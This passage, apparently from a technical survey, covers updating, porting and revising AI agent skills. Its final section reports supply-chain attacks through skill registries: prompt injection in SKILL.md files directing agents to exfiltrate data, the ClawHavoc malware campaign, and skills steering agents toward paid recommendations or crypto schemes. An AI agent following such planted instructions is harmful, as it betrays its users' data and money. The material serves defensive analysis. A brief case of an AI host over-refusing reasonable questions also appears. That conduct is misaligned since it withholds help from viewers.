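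- **Compensation.** The system makes a second change that offsets the first, such as a refund. The result counts as equivalent only by a looser standard, for example if one compares balances and ignores the bank's records.

Replacing `convert-currency` therefore corrects future claims, but the agent has to deal separately with claims it has already paid at the wrong rate.

### From one process to several

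Shi and colleagues implemented the calculus in a framework called Cordis. Its core library tracks effects and dependencies. A separate loader reads a configuration that lists the wanted components, changes the running system to match it, and can replace a component's code in place.

DeepSeek Harness applies the calculus to agents. Every part of the agent is a plugin, and all the plugins run in a single Node.js process with the session log. This makes planned changes fast, but if the process crashes, the agent loses the plugins, the session and the inverses.

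Jia and colleagues wanted to keep the calculus's guarantees without depending on any single process. They set out four conditions and built a software kit called Logos to meet them:

- **State placement (C1):** x = ω(S). The function ω builds the model's input x from the session state S, which is stored outside the model call. Any process that can read S can prepare the next turn.
- **Record carrier (C2):** if ρ<sub>C</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) ≃ g<sub>i</sub> for every i, then Φ<sub>C</sub>(T) ≃ Φ<sub>D</sub>. If the transcript T records an equivalent of the inverse g<sub>i</sub> for every action a<sub>i</sub>, the combined undo that a new process rebuilds from T is equivalent to the one the original process would have run. The symbol ≃ stands for observational equivalence.
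- **Recovery (C3):** if c<sub>m</sub> ⊥ c<sub>n</sub>, then rec(c<sub>m</sub>) ⊆ p(c<sub>m</sub>). If two components are independent, each one's recovery data stays in its own process p, so one can recover without the other. As worded, this sits uneasily with C2, which puts every inverse in the transcript.
- **Finding providers (C4):** resolve(c, t) = R<sub>t</sub>(c), where R<sub>t</sub> = fold(e<sub>1</sub> … e<sub>t</sub>). To find a provider of tool c at time t, a process looks it up in a table R<sub>t</sub>. It builds this table by applying all announcements so far, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>t</sub>, in order.

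In Logos, the transcript is a text file that no process owns. Processes can add entries but can't change or delete them, and Logos writes each entry before announcing it to the other processes. Each tool runs as a separate process, and the processes communicate through a router. The router keeps the routing table but no session data, so a new router can rebuild the table from the announcements.

The table can list several providers of the same tool. This allows a replacement without the gap in the basic calculus:

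| Announcement | Providers of `convert` afterwards |
|---|---|
| Old version comes online | Old version |
| New version comes online | Old and new versions |
| Old version goes offline | New version |

`post-to-ledger` requests `convert` by name, so it can switch to the new version without restarting. If the old version goes offline first, callers get an error naming the missing tool until the new version arrives. Before going offline, a provider should announce it and wait for the components that use it, but the router doesn't enforce this.

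### Recovery after a crash

If the process that runs a session dies, a new process takes over its identity, reads the transcript, rebuilds the conversation and continues. It repeats only the calls that the transcript doesn't contain. Jia and colleagues killed 80 sessions, 20 at each of four points in a tool call, and all 80 ran to completion. Sessions repeated four rounds of tool calls if they died before Logos had recorded the result, three if they died after the recording but before the announcement, and two if they died after the announcement.

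This works because repeating the test tools' calls did no harm. But if the session's process died after `post-to-ledger` paid a claim and before the result was recorded, the new process would pay the claim again. Logos therefore accepts only calls that are safe to repeat or that carry a unique key. Payments without such a key must be withheld or compensated for. Logos also doesn't force each entry to disk, so the latest entries may be lost if the whole machine fails.

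In another test, the researchers killed the router 20 times. Sessions kept running each time, and message delivery resumed after a median of 858 milliseconds.

### What happened when tools crashed

Jia and colleagues compared Logos with DeepSeek Harness and with an MCP configuration. In the MCP configuration, the tools run as separate servers, but a single host process keeps the session and the list of tools. Each system attempted the same 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a user gives instructions over several turns. The researchers scheduled one fault per task, killing the tool process at its first call in the second turn. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the fault occurred in 197 tasks for each system. After 60 seconds, a separate program restarted the tool with its working data erased. The researchers did not allow any user instruction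 to be sent twice.

| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Logos | MCP | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions kept | 197 of 197 | 197 of 197 | 0 of 197 |
| Calls to the dead tool | 0 | 1,212 | 189 |
| Records lost | 0 | 0 | 1,293 |
| Calls repeated after recovery | 192 | 125 | 314 |
| Task success without faults | 82.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Task success with faults | 60.0% | 53.0% | 21.0% |
| Time per successful task | 3.14 min | 1.40 min | 1.54 min |

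DeepSeek Harness lost all 197 sessions partly because of how the test defined a loss. In 178 of them, its main process was still running after the 60 seconds but had no way to reconnect the tool. Reopening the session counted as a loss because nobody could resend the earlier instructions. Even so, the fault did real damage, as task success fell from 83% to 21%. The test used a pre-release version, and later versions may handle this fault better.

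The difference between Logos and MCP is less clear. MCP doesn't notify the model when a tool stops working, so the model kept calling it. But the gap in task success was only 14 tasks out of 200, and each task ran once, so it could be due to chance. With a second model, mimo-v2.5-pro, both systems succeeded on 62.5% of tasks, and MCP had the higher official benchmark score, 44.0% against 37.5%. Logos also took longer per successful task with both models.

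A simple change to the host removed even that gap. When a call failed because the connection was down, the host withheld the failure from the model, waited for the tool to return and sent the call again. With this policy, task success rose to 75.0% for MCP and 74.5% for Logos, and the official scores to 69.5% and 66.0%. Jia and colleagues argue that pass rates shouldn't decide the comparison, because Logos still lost no records and made no calls to an unavailable tool. A developer who mainly wants to finish tasks after a tool crash could add this policy to an existing MCP host and get about the same benefit.

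Logos should have a larger advantage when the process running the session dies, but this comparison did not include a test that killed the MCP host. It also left out durable-execution systems such as Temporal, which already resume interrupted work from an append-only history. The evidence therefore shows that Logos can recover a session, but not that it does so better than established alternatives.

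Logos also had no advantage in success in a smaller trial with longer tasks, because both Logos and MCP completed every task. Each system ran 40 tasks in which a main agent delegated work to four others. Each had 17 faults, but only three were killed processes. In the three tasks with killed processes, Logos took 177, 322 and 461 seconds, while MCP took 113, 114 and 232. Logos was faster in tasks without faults, with a median of 44 seconds against 62 for MCP.

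### Planned changes

Updating a skill is a planned change, unlike a crash, which tests recovery. To test planned changes, Jia and colleagues ran 90 long sessions, which they call chains, with mimo-v2.5-pro as the model. Each chain had eight benchmark tasks and 24 or 25 user turns. In half of the chains, they added, removed or replaced one tool during the fourth task. The other half were controls. They made each kind of change in five chains per system, for a total of 45 changes.

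All 45 changes succeeded without a restart of the host. The table gives median times for the change itself.

| | Logos | MCP | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool | 187 ms | 410 ms | 1 ms |
| Removing a tool | 1 ms | 411 ms | 1 ms |
| Replacing a tool | 60 ms | 2,132 ms | 1 ms |
| Failed test calls during a replacement | 0 | 1 per chain | 0 |
| Model's calls to a removed tool | 0 | 1 per chain | 1 to 2 per chain |

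DeepSeek Harness had done worst after crashes, but it made the fastest changes because it only had to update a registration inside its own process. However, its models still called removed tools. Logos takes a tool off the model's list as soon as the tool goes offline, whereas DeepSeek Harness keeps the old list until the next turn, and MCP keeps it until the host fetches a new one. The calls to removed tools happened before the lists were updated. They returned errors, so they did little harm here, but a tool that was still running after its removal could have acted on them.

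DeepSeek Harness also slows down when many components depend on the one being removed, because it reruns the setup of each in turn. In a separate test where each setup took 50 milliseconds, restoring 5 dependents took 251 milliseconds and restoring 20 took 1,003. An unrelated session in the same process was frozen for nearly all of those 1,003 milliseconds. In Logos, starting one new process took 126 milliseconds with 20 dependents, and the unrelated session kept running. Sending messages between separate processes adds about 0.2 milliseconds per message, but this is negligible next to a model call.

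The replacements in these trials were as easy as possible. The tool was a pure function, so its output depended only on its input, and it kept no data between calls. The researchers replaced a Python version with a Node.js version that gave the same outputs, with no connection to close, setting to restore or cache to hand over. The trials therefore support the claim that an agent can switch providers during a session, but they barely test the more difficult part of the calculus, which is undoing what the old component did. They also give no evidence on whether a new version that behaves differently works as well as the old one.

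Five chains per condition are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Jia and colleagues also designed the conditions, built Logos and ran the comparison themselves, on a single machine. They have published their code and measurements, so others could repeat the tests.

### Why AEROS reports a perfect swap rate

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *AEROS*, describe an architecture in which one persistent agent controls a robot and gains abilities from installable modules. To test swapping skills, they started a simulated robot arm with a module for making dumplings, then loaded a second module for cleaning a table after it had finished. They report that the robot then cleaned the table in all 100 trials.

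The test only added a module, so "swap" overstates what it did. It didn't remove the dumpling module or replace it with another version, so nothing had to be undone and no component lost something it needed. The test added an entry to a registry that accepts every well-formed module. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% rate holds by construction. More trials could reveal a programming error, but they couldn't show that the method is more or less reliable.

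According to the paper, the test matters because the agent used the new module. But the planner was a fixed set of rules, and each module came with its own planning routine, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would notice a new skill. The comparison with a robot that had the module from the start doesn't help much either, because the paper gives that robot's success rate as 87%, while the results it refers to list 51% for table cleaning with a fixed plan and 100% with replanning.

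Logos provides some evidence that agents will use tools added while they are running. In the planned-change trial, models called every newly added tool. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote a new tool while the system was running, and an agent started using a tool written this way in all 10 trials, even though no prompt named it. Models often fail to load the skills they need from large libraries, but these agents had far fewer tools to choose from.

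### Instructions that stay in the context

Unloading a skill's code stops it from running, but removing a skill's instructions is harder. Once the model has read the SKILL.md of `convert-currency`, the text is part of the conversation, and the harness normally sends it to the model again on every turn, even if the skill's folder has been deleted. Many skills contain only instructions, so for them this problem matters more than unloading code.

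Suppose the old version of a skill rounds amounts to two decimals and the new one rounds to whole euros. If the harness loads the new version without removing the old one, the context contains both rules. The model may follow the newer one, but nothing in the harness forces it to.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) offers some evidence that the old text would keep its influence. The study changed parts of skills and measured the effect on 300 logic problems and 283 mathematics problems per condition. Renaming a skill largely preserved its effect, whereas putting a different procedure under the old name removed the largest gains. Removing a skill's name from the list while leaving its procedure in the context may therefore change little. The evidence is indirect because the study compared versions of a skill and did not remove one partway through a task.

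A harness can leave a retired skill's instructions out of the model's next input, much as Logos already shortens long tool results in the view of the transcript it gives the model. But the agent's own messages would remain, including amounts it converted under the old rule and remarks such as "rounding to two decimals, as the skill requires", which would show the model the old rule again.

In the terms of the calculus, deleting text is the inverse of adding it to a conversation. But the model's later messages depend on the skill's text, because the model wrote them after reading it, so deleting the skill doesn't produce the conversation that would have taken place without it.

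*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) deals with a similar problem in training. Developers can teach a model to work without a skill by training it on records of an agent's successful runs with that skill. The recorded reasoning may then refer to guidance that the new model can't see. The paper calls such statements context-misaligned, and identifies them by checking whether the context supports each reference when the skill is included but not when it is removed. A harness could use a similar check to find messages that still rely on a retired skill.

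*OBLIVION* (2026) comes closest to testing removal itself. It measures whether a deployed agent can rebuild a skill after someone has revoked it. The agent may still have helper scripts, memory entries, registry records and histories of earlier tasks that contain parts of the procedure. This differs somewhat from the question of whether a model keeps following a rule that is still in its context, because an agent might fail to rebuild a complete skill but still apply one of its rules. The Logos trial doesn't settle the second question either, because it removed a tool from the model's list, which is a much clearer signal than an old instruction that no longer applies.

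Removing a skill is harder still if the agent has learned from it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's assets, such as its skills and memory, from changes to its architecture and to the model's parameters. The deeper the change, the harder it is to trace or reverse. If the agent has saved the old rounding rule as a note, someone can find and delete it, but if a developer has trained the model on conversations that used the rule, there is no separate text to delete.

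Running the skill in a separate session, as some harnesses already can, avoids much of the problem. The skill's instructions never enter the main conversation, so the main agent has no old version to follow, and the next call can start a new session with the new version. Results from earlier calls do remain in the main conversation.

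## Does a skill keep working after it is updated or moved to another agent?

A skill that works in one agent can fail in another, even if the skill is unchanged. An update can improve a skill's results on most tasks and worsen them on the rest. In one test with four models, skills kept most of their benefit when moved to a different model, but there is much less evidence about moves to a different harness. Skills that agents revise from their own experience usually raise scores, though some make the agent perform worse than it would with no skill.

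### Why the same file can behave differently

The Agent Skills format specifies what a skill folder must contain, so a harness can easily check that a copy of `convert-currency` is valid. How the agent uses the skill also depends on the model, the tools, the available context space and the harness. Models can respond differently to the same instruction, as GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b did when Stojanovska and colleagues told specialists to report inaccessible pages.

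Tools with the same purpose can have different interfaces. Suppose `convert-currency` tells the agent to request the rate for the receipt's date, but the new agent's tool only returns today's rate. The agent may then convert an old receipt at the wrong rate without an error message. A smaller context window can also cause silent failures, because the harness has to shorten the conversation sooner and may drop the rounding rule.

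Harness developers also use the same words for different things. Fan and Lan (2026) point out in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that an agent's "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store or just the text in the model's context. If a skill includes an instruction to keep an exchange rate in memory, the rate might last for months in one agent and disappear at the end of the session in another.

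Scripts add further dependencies. Zhou and colleagues note that skills with code need continuing work on versions, tests and dependencies, and that skills combining code with text need the most coordination. For example, if a new version of the conversion script returns cents while SKILL.md still refers to euros, the skill gives wrong amounts even though both files are valid.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* rates text skills as fully portable, code skills as partly portable because the new agent must be able to call the same runtime, and skills stored in a model's parameters as not portable. These ratings cover whether another model can use a skill at all, not whether it will get the same results.

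Some skills also have working state. XSkill stores Markdown skills together with records of past experience, and MUSE-Autoskill gives each skill its own memory. Moving only the SKILL.md leaves this material behind, but moving it too is risky because it may describe tools or folders that the new agent doesn't have.

### What compatibility means for instructions in prose

Software developers often use version numbers with three parts, such as 1.2.3. In semantic versioning, a common convention, they raise the first number when an update may break programs that use the component, the second when they add functions, and the third when they fix errors. If only the second or third number has changed, the interface should still work as before.

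This promise is useful for code because other programs depend on the interface, but a skill's instructions have no comparable interface. If an author changes "round to two decimals" to "round sensibly", the agent may post different amounts. The name, description and tools stay the same, so a version number based on the interface would hardly change. Correcting the description may also change when the agent loads the skill.

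Compatibility for a skill therefore has to refer to results. Let P(s, a, t) be the chance that agent a completes a task of type t acceptably with skill s, where the agent includes its model, harness and tools. A new version s′ is compatible with the old one if

P(s′, a, t) ≥ P(s, a, t) − ε

for every type of task that matters, where ε is the largest loss the owner will accept.

The condition has to hold for each type separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose 90% of claims are in euros and 10% in foreign currencies. A new version raises the success rate on euro claims from 95% to 98% and lowers it on foreign claims from 90% to 70%. The overall rate rises from 94.5% to 95.2%, although the agent now fails on three times as many foreign claims.

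When a skill moves to another agent, the new agent should run the same tasks with and without it, because comparing success before and after the move may not reveal whether the skill helps. Suppose an agent completes 60% of claims without a skill and 80% with it, while a stronger agent completes 85% without it and 82% with it. Success with the skill is higher after the move to the stronger agent, but the skill lowers that agent's success by three percentage points. The results should also meet the company's standard.

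Unlike a version number, a test record can list the skill's version together with the model, the harness, the tools and the results for each type of task. If the skill, model, harness or tools change, the old results become weaker evidence that the skill works.

### Moving a skill to another model

*VCE-Skill* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest published figures on moving skills between models. The researchers developed skills with the model Qwen3.5-27B using SkillOpt, a method that repeatedly edits a skill and keeps the edits that pass a validation test. They then gave the skills to three other models and tested them on five benchmarks, which cover questions based on web searches, office documents, household tasks in a text game, spreadsheets and tool calls. The table shows the average scores and, for comparison, the scores of skills that SkillOpt developed with each of the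 three models.

| Model using the skill | No skill | Skill from Qwen3.5-27B | Skill developed with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.0 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7 | 68.1 | 68.8 |

On GPT-5.2, the moved skills provided 77% of the gain from a skill developed with that model. The equivalent figures were 98% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91% on Claude Sonnet 5. All three models scored higher with the moved skills than with no skill on every benchmark, although in one case by only 0.7 points.

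This is good evidence that a skill can work with models other than the one that helped write it. However, without a skill, Qwen3.5-27B was the weakest of the four models, so these moves all went from a weaker model to a stronger one. A company that wants to save money would instead develop a skill with an expensive model and use it with a cheap one. That may be harder, because a strong model could leave out steps that a weaker one needs.

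### Moving a skill to another harness

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested a larger change. They turned runs from Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex into a SKILL.md and a "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of the steps in those runs. They then gave both to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and compared the results with those of the same agent without either.

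The design is sound because both kinds of guidance come from the same runs. But the paper shows the results only in a chart, without exact numbers, so it is hard to estimate how much of a skill's benefit survives the move. The model and the harness also changed together, so separating their effects would require running one model in two harnesses with the same skill.

The paper's other experiments, in which each agent used guidance from its own runs, suggest that the best kind of guidance depends on the agent. The researchers varied how many of the source runs had succeeded. On two of the three benchmarks, skills beat workflow memory in 20 of 24 comparisons. On the third, Terminal-Bench-Pro, skills did better in three of six comparisons with Codex but one of six with Gemini CLI. A developer who chose skills because they worked well in Codex might have done better with workflow memory in Gemini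 CLI.

Jiang and colleagues also had a language model examine 528 sets of runs, comparing those with a skill, with workflow memory and with neither. It judged that the skill helped mainly by giving the agent a procedure in 65.7% of cases, and mainly by supplying missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Environment setup failed in 5.3% of runs without guidance, but in 0.2% of runs with a skill. The useful content included installation steps, folder conventions and ways around missing software. These details are likely to differ in another environment, so some of a skill's most helpful instructions may be the first to fail after a move.

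In another 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance, for example by following it mechanically after its assumptions no longer held. The labels are imperfect, since the judge also classed 10.4% of the runs without guidance as successes guided by a skill.

### Compiling a skill for each agent

An author who writes a separate version of a skill for each harness has to repeat every correction in all of them. The SkCC compiler can reduce this work by translating the skill into a typed intermediate form, from which it generates a version for each target agent.

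For `convert-currency`, an intermediate form could record that the skill needs an amount, a currency and a date, must look up a rate before converting, and returns an amount in euros. For each harness, the compiler would fill in the right tool name and arrange the instructions as that harness requires. If a harness had no tool for historical rates, the compiler could report this before anyone used the skill.

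Such a form can preserve names, types, dependencies and the order of steps if the first translation captures them correctly, but it can't ensure that two models apply "use the previous working day" in the same way. Even if the compiler copies that instruction exactly, one model may exclude a bank holiday that the other counts as a working day, so the compiled skill still needs testing on each agent.

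Compiling a skill may also change more than its format. With AIP, the compiling model wrote new scripts. A fair test of portability would have to separate such additions from the translation.

### Skills that agents write and revise

An agent can turn a record of its own work into a skill and revise that skill after later runs. The skill's quality depends heavily on the runs it is based on. Jiang and colleagues had a model write skills from five runs of a task and tested them on the same task. The table shows the success rates for skills written from five successful runs and from five failed runs.

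| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

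In every row, skills from successful runs helped and skills from failed runs did harm. The gains probably overstate how much a skill would help on a new task, because the model had already seen successful solutions to the test task. This also makes the losses more worrying, since even a skill written for the test task could make the agent worse.

Telling the model which runs had succeeded often led to better skills. With skills based on three successful runs and two failed ones, Gemini CLI scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 when the model had this information and 40.0% when it didn't, compared with 50.0% with no skill. Without the information, the model may have copied steps from failed runs into the skill. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, however, Gemini CLI did better without the information for the same mix of runs (63.9% against 54.6%). So an agent shouldn't learn from unlabeled runs by default,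 but labeling them doesn't guarantee a better skill.

A skill can still make an agent perform worse after repeated revision. Chen and colleagues tested EvoSkill, which revises skills after failures, with four models on five benchmarks. In 3 of the 20 combinations, the model scored lower with the revised skill than with no skill. Two of the three involved Claude Sonnet 5, which was the strongest of the four models when tested without a skill.

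### Learning from how other skills have changed

An agent that revises a skill from its own runs can only learn from problems that occurred during those runs. Chen and colleagues found that 372 of 400 such changes to skills for tool calls affected the instructions, as did 379 of 400 changes to skills for answering questions from searches. Human authors on GitHub and ClawHub more often changed other parts too, such as scripts.

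VCE-Skill uses these public changes as a second source of ideas. It works as follows:

1. It compares each public version of a skill with the next one and separates the differences into individual changes.
2. For each change, it records the affected part, what the author did and why. For example, an author may have added a check that an input file exists, so that the skill doesn't run without it.
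3. It combines similar changes into general lessons and leaves out details that apply only to one skill.
4. When an agent wants to revise its own skill, VCE-Skill selects relevant lessons and combines them with the changes suggested by the agent's runs.

At first, both sources have a weight of 0.5. After each revision, VCE-Skill adjusts the weight λ of the public lessons by the rule

λ<sub>new</sub> = clip(λ + 0.1 × f<sub>V</sub> × f<sub>S</sub>, 0.3, 0.7).

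Here f<sub>V</sub> is 1 if the validation score improved and −1 if it didn't, and f<sub>S</sub> shows which source contributed more to the revision. The clip function keeps the weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose that of five suggested edits, three from public lessons and one from the agent's runs went into the skill, and the fifth wasn't used. Then f<sub>S</sub> = (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. The weight rises to 0.54 if the score improved and falls to 0.46 if it didn't.

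Chen and colleagues added VCE-Skill to three existing revision methods. Average scores across the four models rose by 3.20 to 4.98 points, using about 10% more tokens than the best existing method. The general lessons seem to be essential, because SkillOpt did worse on all four models when given the raw differences between versions than when given no public material. Raw differences contain many details of someone else's project, which may mislead the agent.

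The skills also worked well on other models. Those developed by SkillOpt and VCE-Skill with Qwen3.5-27B averaged 70.2 on GPT-5.2, 62.4 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73.2 on Claude Sonnet 5. On DeepSeek and Claude, they scored slightly higher than skills the same methods had developed with those models. Chen and colleagues think lessons from many projects make a skill less dependent on one model, which would explain the result, but they didn't test this separately.

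### Deciding whether to accept a revision

Most of these systems test a revision before accepting it. Chen and colleagues describe the usual rule as

s<sub>t+1</sub> = Select(s<sub>t</sub>, s̃<sub>t+1</sub>; V<sub>t</sub>),

where s<sub>t</sub> is the current skill, s̃<sub>t+1</sub> is the proposed revision and V<sub>t</sub> is a set of validation tasks. If the revision meets the standard on these tasks, it replaces the current skill. Otherwise, the current skill stays.

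The tests take several forms. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Voyager and MUSE-Autoskill use unit tests, which run a piece of code and check its result. SkillOpt measures whether the skill helps on tasks the system didn't use to write the revision. ContractSkill checks conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs, while Trace2Skill has a model grade the text. CoEvoSkills pairs the process that writes a skill with a verifier.

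Each kind of test misses some failures. A unit test can confirm that the conversion script multiplies correctly, but not that the agent will choose the right date. Held-out tasks test the whole skill, but only on the cases someone included. If a system tries hundreds of revisions on the same tasks, some will pass by luck, so it also needs a final set of tasks that it hasn't used to choose between revisions.

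*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (TaoLive AIGC LLM Team, 2026) shows, over four rounds of edits, how improvements and regressions can occur together. The team runs an AI host that answers viewers' questions during shopping broadcasts on the Chinese platform Taobao Live. It kept the model fixed, edited the skills and other parts of the harness, and scored each version on the same 482 cases. The accuracy score covers errors such as false product claims, and the effectiveness score measures whether the reply helps the viewer.

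| Version | Main change | Accuracy | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Hand-written skills | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Round 1 | Tool for refusing to reply, and rewritten skills | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| Round 2 | Seven exceptions to the refusal rule | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Round 3 | More rules for rare cases | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| Round 4 | Looser versions of several rules | 91.5 | 90.0 |

In round 1, the host made fewer errors but refused too many reasonable questions. Round 2 corrected the excessive refusals, and the team selected that version. Round 3 added more rules, and both scores fell. The drop in accuracy was only about five replies and could be chance, but the new rules clearly didn't help.

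A test that rejected any loss would have rejected round 1, even though round 1 led to the best version, while a test of accuracy alone would have let it into service. Developers can reasonably keep working on a version with one correctable weakness, as long as it doesn't yet reach users. The team used the same 482 cases to find errors and to choose the winner, so round 2 would probably score somewhat lower on new cases.

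### Training a model to expect changes

The TaoLive team also studied how training a model affects its ability to follow later skill updates. The team wanted a small model because its host has to answer within seconds, but small models needed training to answer well enough. A model trained with one fixed set of skills may memorize their names and wording, and then fail to follow a new version.

During training, the team therefore renamed skills and tools, rewrote and reordered rules, left some rules out, added irrelevant skills, and varied the prompts and automatic checks. The small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, first learned from a stronger model's successful runs. It then practised general tasks to recover abilities it had lost, and finally went through reinforcement learning in a simulated broadcast. The table compares this with training on fixed skills.

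| Training | Original skills | Changed skills | Varied prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| First stage, fixed skills | 89.5 | 88.2 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| All stages, fixed skills | 95.1 | 94.4 | 66.7 | 82.7 |
| All stages, changing skills | 94.8 | 94.6 | 77.6 | 83.5 |

Comparing the last two rows is more informative than comparing the second and last, which the report emphasises, because both models in the last two rows went through all three stages. These models did almost equally well with changed skills, so this test gives little reason to vary the skills in training. With varied prompts, however, the model trained on fixed skills scored 10.9 points lower than the one trained on varied skills and did worse than before any training.

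A second test used real edits. The developers looked at 500 cases, revised the prompt and the skills to make replies sound more natural, and applied the same revisions to two models. On 1,000 new cases, errors fell by 51.7% for the model trained with changing skills and by 18.1% for the model trained with fixed skills. This supports the idea that training affects how well a model responds to later updates. However, the second model had also completed only the first of three training stages, which may account for part of the difference.

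A company that trains a model around its current skills may therefore make those skills harder to update. Before relying on the model with revised skills, the company should test it on them, including on revisions unlike the variations used in training.

### A safe way to update a skill

Suppose the company has a new version of `convert-currency` and agents are processing claims all day. It could update the skill as follows:

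1. **Save the old version.** The company keeps the complete folder and a record of the model, harness and tools that it worked with. A lockfile can identify the exact contents.
2. **Test both versions on past claims.** The agents run without access to the real ledger, and someone compares the results for each type of claim.
3. **Let running claims finish with the old version.** Only new claims can use the new one.
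4. **Give the new version a small share of new claims.** Each claim keeps its assigned version until it is complete.
5. **Promote the new version or roll back.** The company sets the conditions for both before it sees the results.

Saving the old version of a skill matters because it can be hard to reconstruct. In round 4, the TaoLive team loosened several rules to undo the damage from round 3, but effectiveness fell further. Restoring the saved files from round 2 would bring back the exact instructions that had worked.

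The third step prevents a claim from mixing two sets of rules. If the old version rounds each item on a receipt and the new one rounds only the total, an agent that switches halfway through a claim may do both. The harness has to tie each claim to one version and keep both versions available for a while, even if it can swap them instantly. If the old version is dangerous, for example because it leaks credentials, the company should instead stop the running claims and check them by hand.

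For the fourth step, the trial has to be large enough to detect the errors that matter. If the old version gets 2% of claims wrong and the new one 4%, testing each on 100 claims would produce about two errors against four, which could easily be chance. Testing each on 2,000 claims would produce about 40 errors against 80, a difference very unlikely to occur by chance. Rare types of claim may need a separate test, because a small share of traffic might not include any.

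One way to divide the traffic is to assign each user to one of the two systems, as the TaoLive team did in a live trial with about 395,000 visitors in the new group and 1.58 million in the old one. The new system had 0.91% more product-page views per visitor. The trial compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show the effect of any one skill. Page views are also a poor measure of whether the answers were correct. For expense claims, the number of entries that accountants have to correct would be a better measure.

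Rolling back the skill can't reverse payments, so the company could begin the trial by having the new version calculate amounts while the old version still posts them. It can then compare the results before letting the new version post anything. This is also worth doing when a provider replaces the model, because the skill may behave differently even though its files and version number stay the same.

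## What attacks have come through skill registries, and how common are they?

An attacker can try to take over other people's agents by publishing a malicious skill and waiting for them to install it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they trust. In 2026, security companies reported two campaigns of several hundred skills each, along with smaller ones. Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 17%, mainly because researchers looked at different registries and counted different things. Other skills have unintended flaws that an attacker could exploit.

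### Old methods and a new one

Several attacks on code packages in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, also work on skills. An attacker can give a malicious package or skill a lookalike name, such as `convert-curency`, and wait for someone to make a typing mistake. They can also publish a harmless one and add malicious code once people rely on it. An attacker may not have to publish anything if an honest author has included an outdated library with a known flaw.

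Skills give attackers a new method because agents act on a skill's documentation. In an ordinary package, the harmful part has to be in the code, since only people read the manual. But an attacker could use one sentence in the SKILL.md of `convert-currency` to tell the agent to send a copy of each receipt to an outsider, without any script. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent already has the user's permissions.

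The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 26% of the suspicious skills contained prompt injection (text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions) or a similar manipulation through tools, and 44% told the agent to send data out. None of them ran code during installation, but 16% of the suspicious MCP servers ran code when installed or loaded. The percentages for skills appear to be shares of those Ox had already flagged, so they don't measure how common such skills are overall.

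### ClawHavoc

The first large campaign targeted ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 to be malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

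The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video downloaders and stock-market tools, and nearly 30 had names similar to ClawHub's own software. Their documentation looked professional but told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent to collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the program recorded keystrokes. The skill itself didn't have to contain any malware, because the malware was stored elsewhere.

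The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two searched a betting market as advertised, but one line among hundreds of working code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent out the agent's saved credentials.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because ClawHub was growing faster. Koi sells protection against such skills, but the main finding doesn't depend on Koi alone. Koi published the names of the first 341, and The Hacker News reports that another group, OpenSourceMalware, found the same campaign.

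ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and still found five malicious skills available for download. Two repeated the ClawHavoc method with new servers, and another got past the scanners with an unusually large file.

The remaining two contained no malware in the usual sense. One, `money-radar`, was presented as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and had to recommend them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. The other, `letssendit`, had agents pool cryptocurrency so its operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. Virus scanners have little to detect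 in such skills because the agent does the damage by following the skill's instructions.

### Changes after review

If a skill's SKILL.md sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, the page's owner can change them after the skill has been reviewed. The skill's own files stay the same, so a lockfile wouldn't reveal the change.

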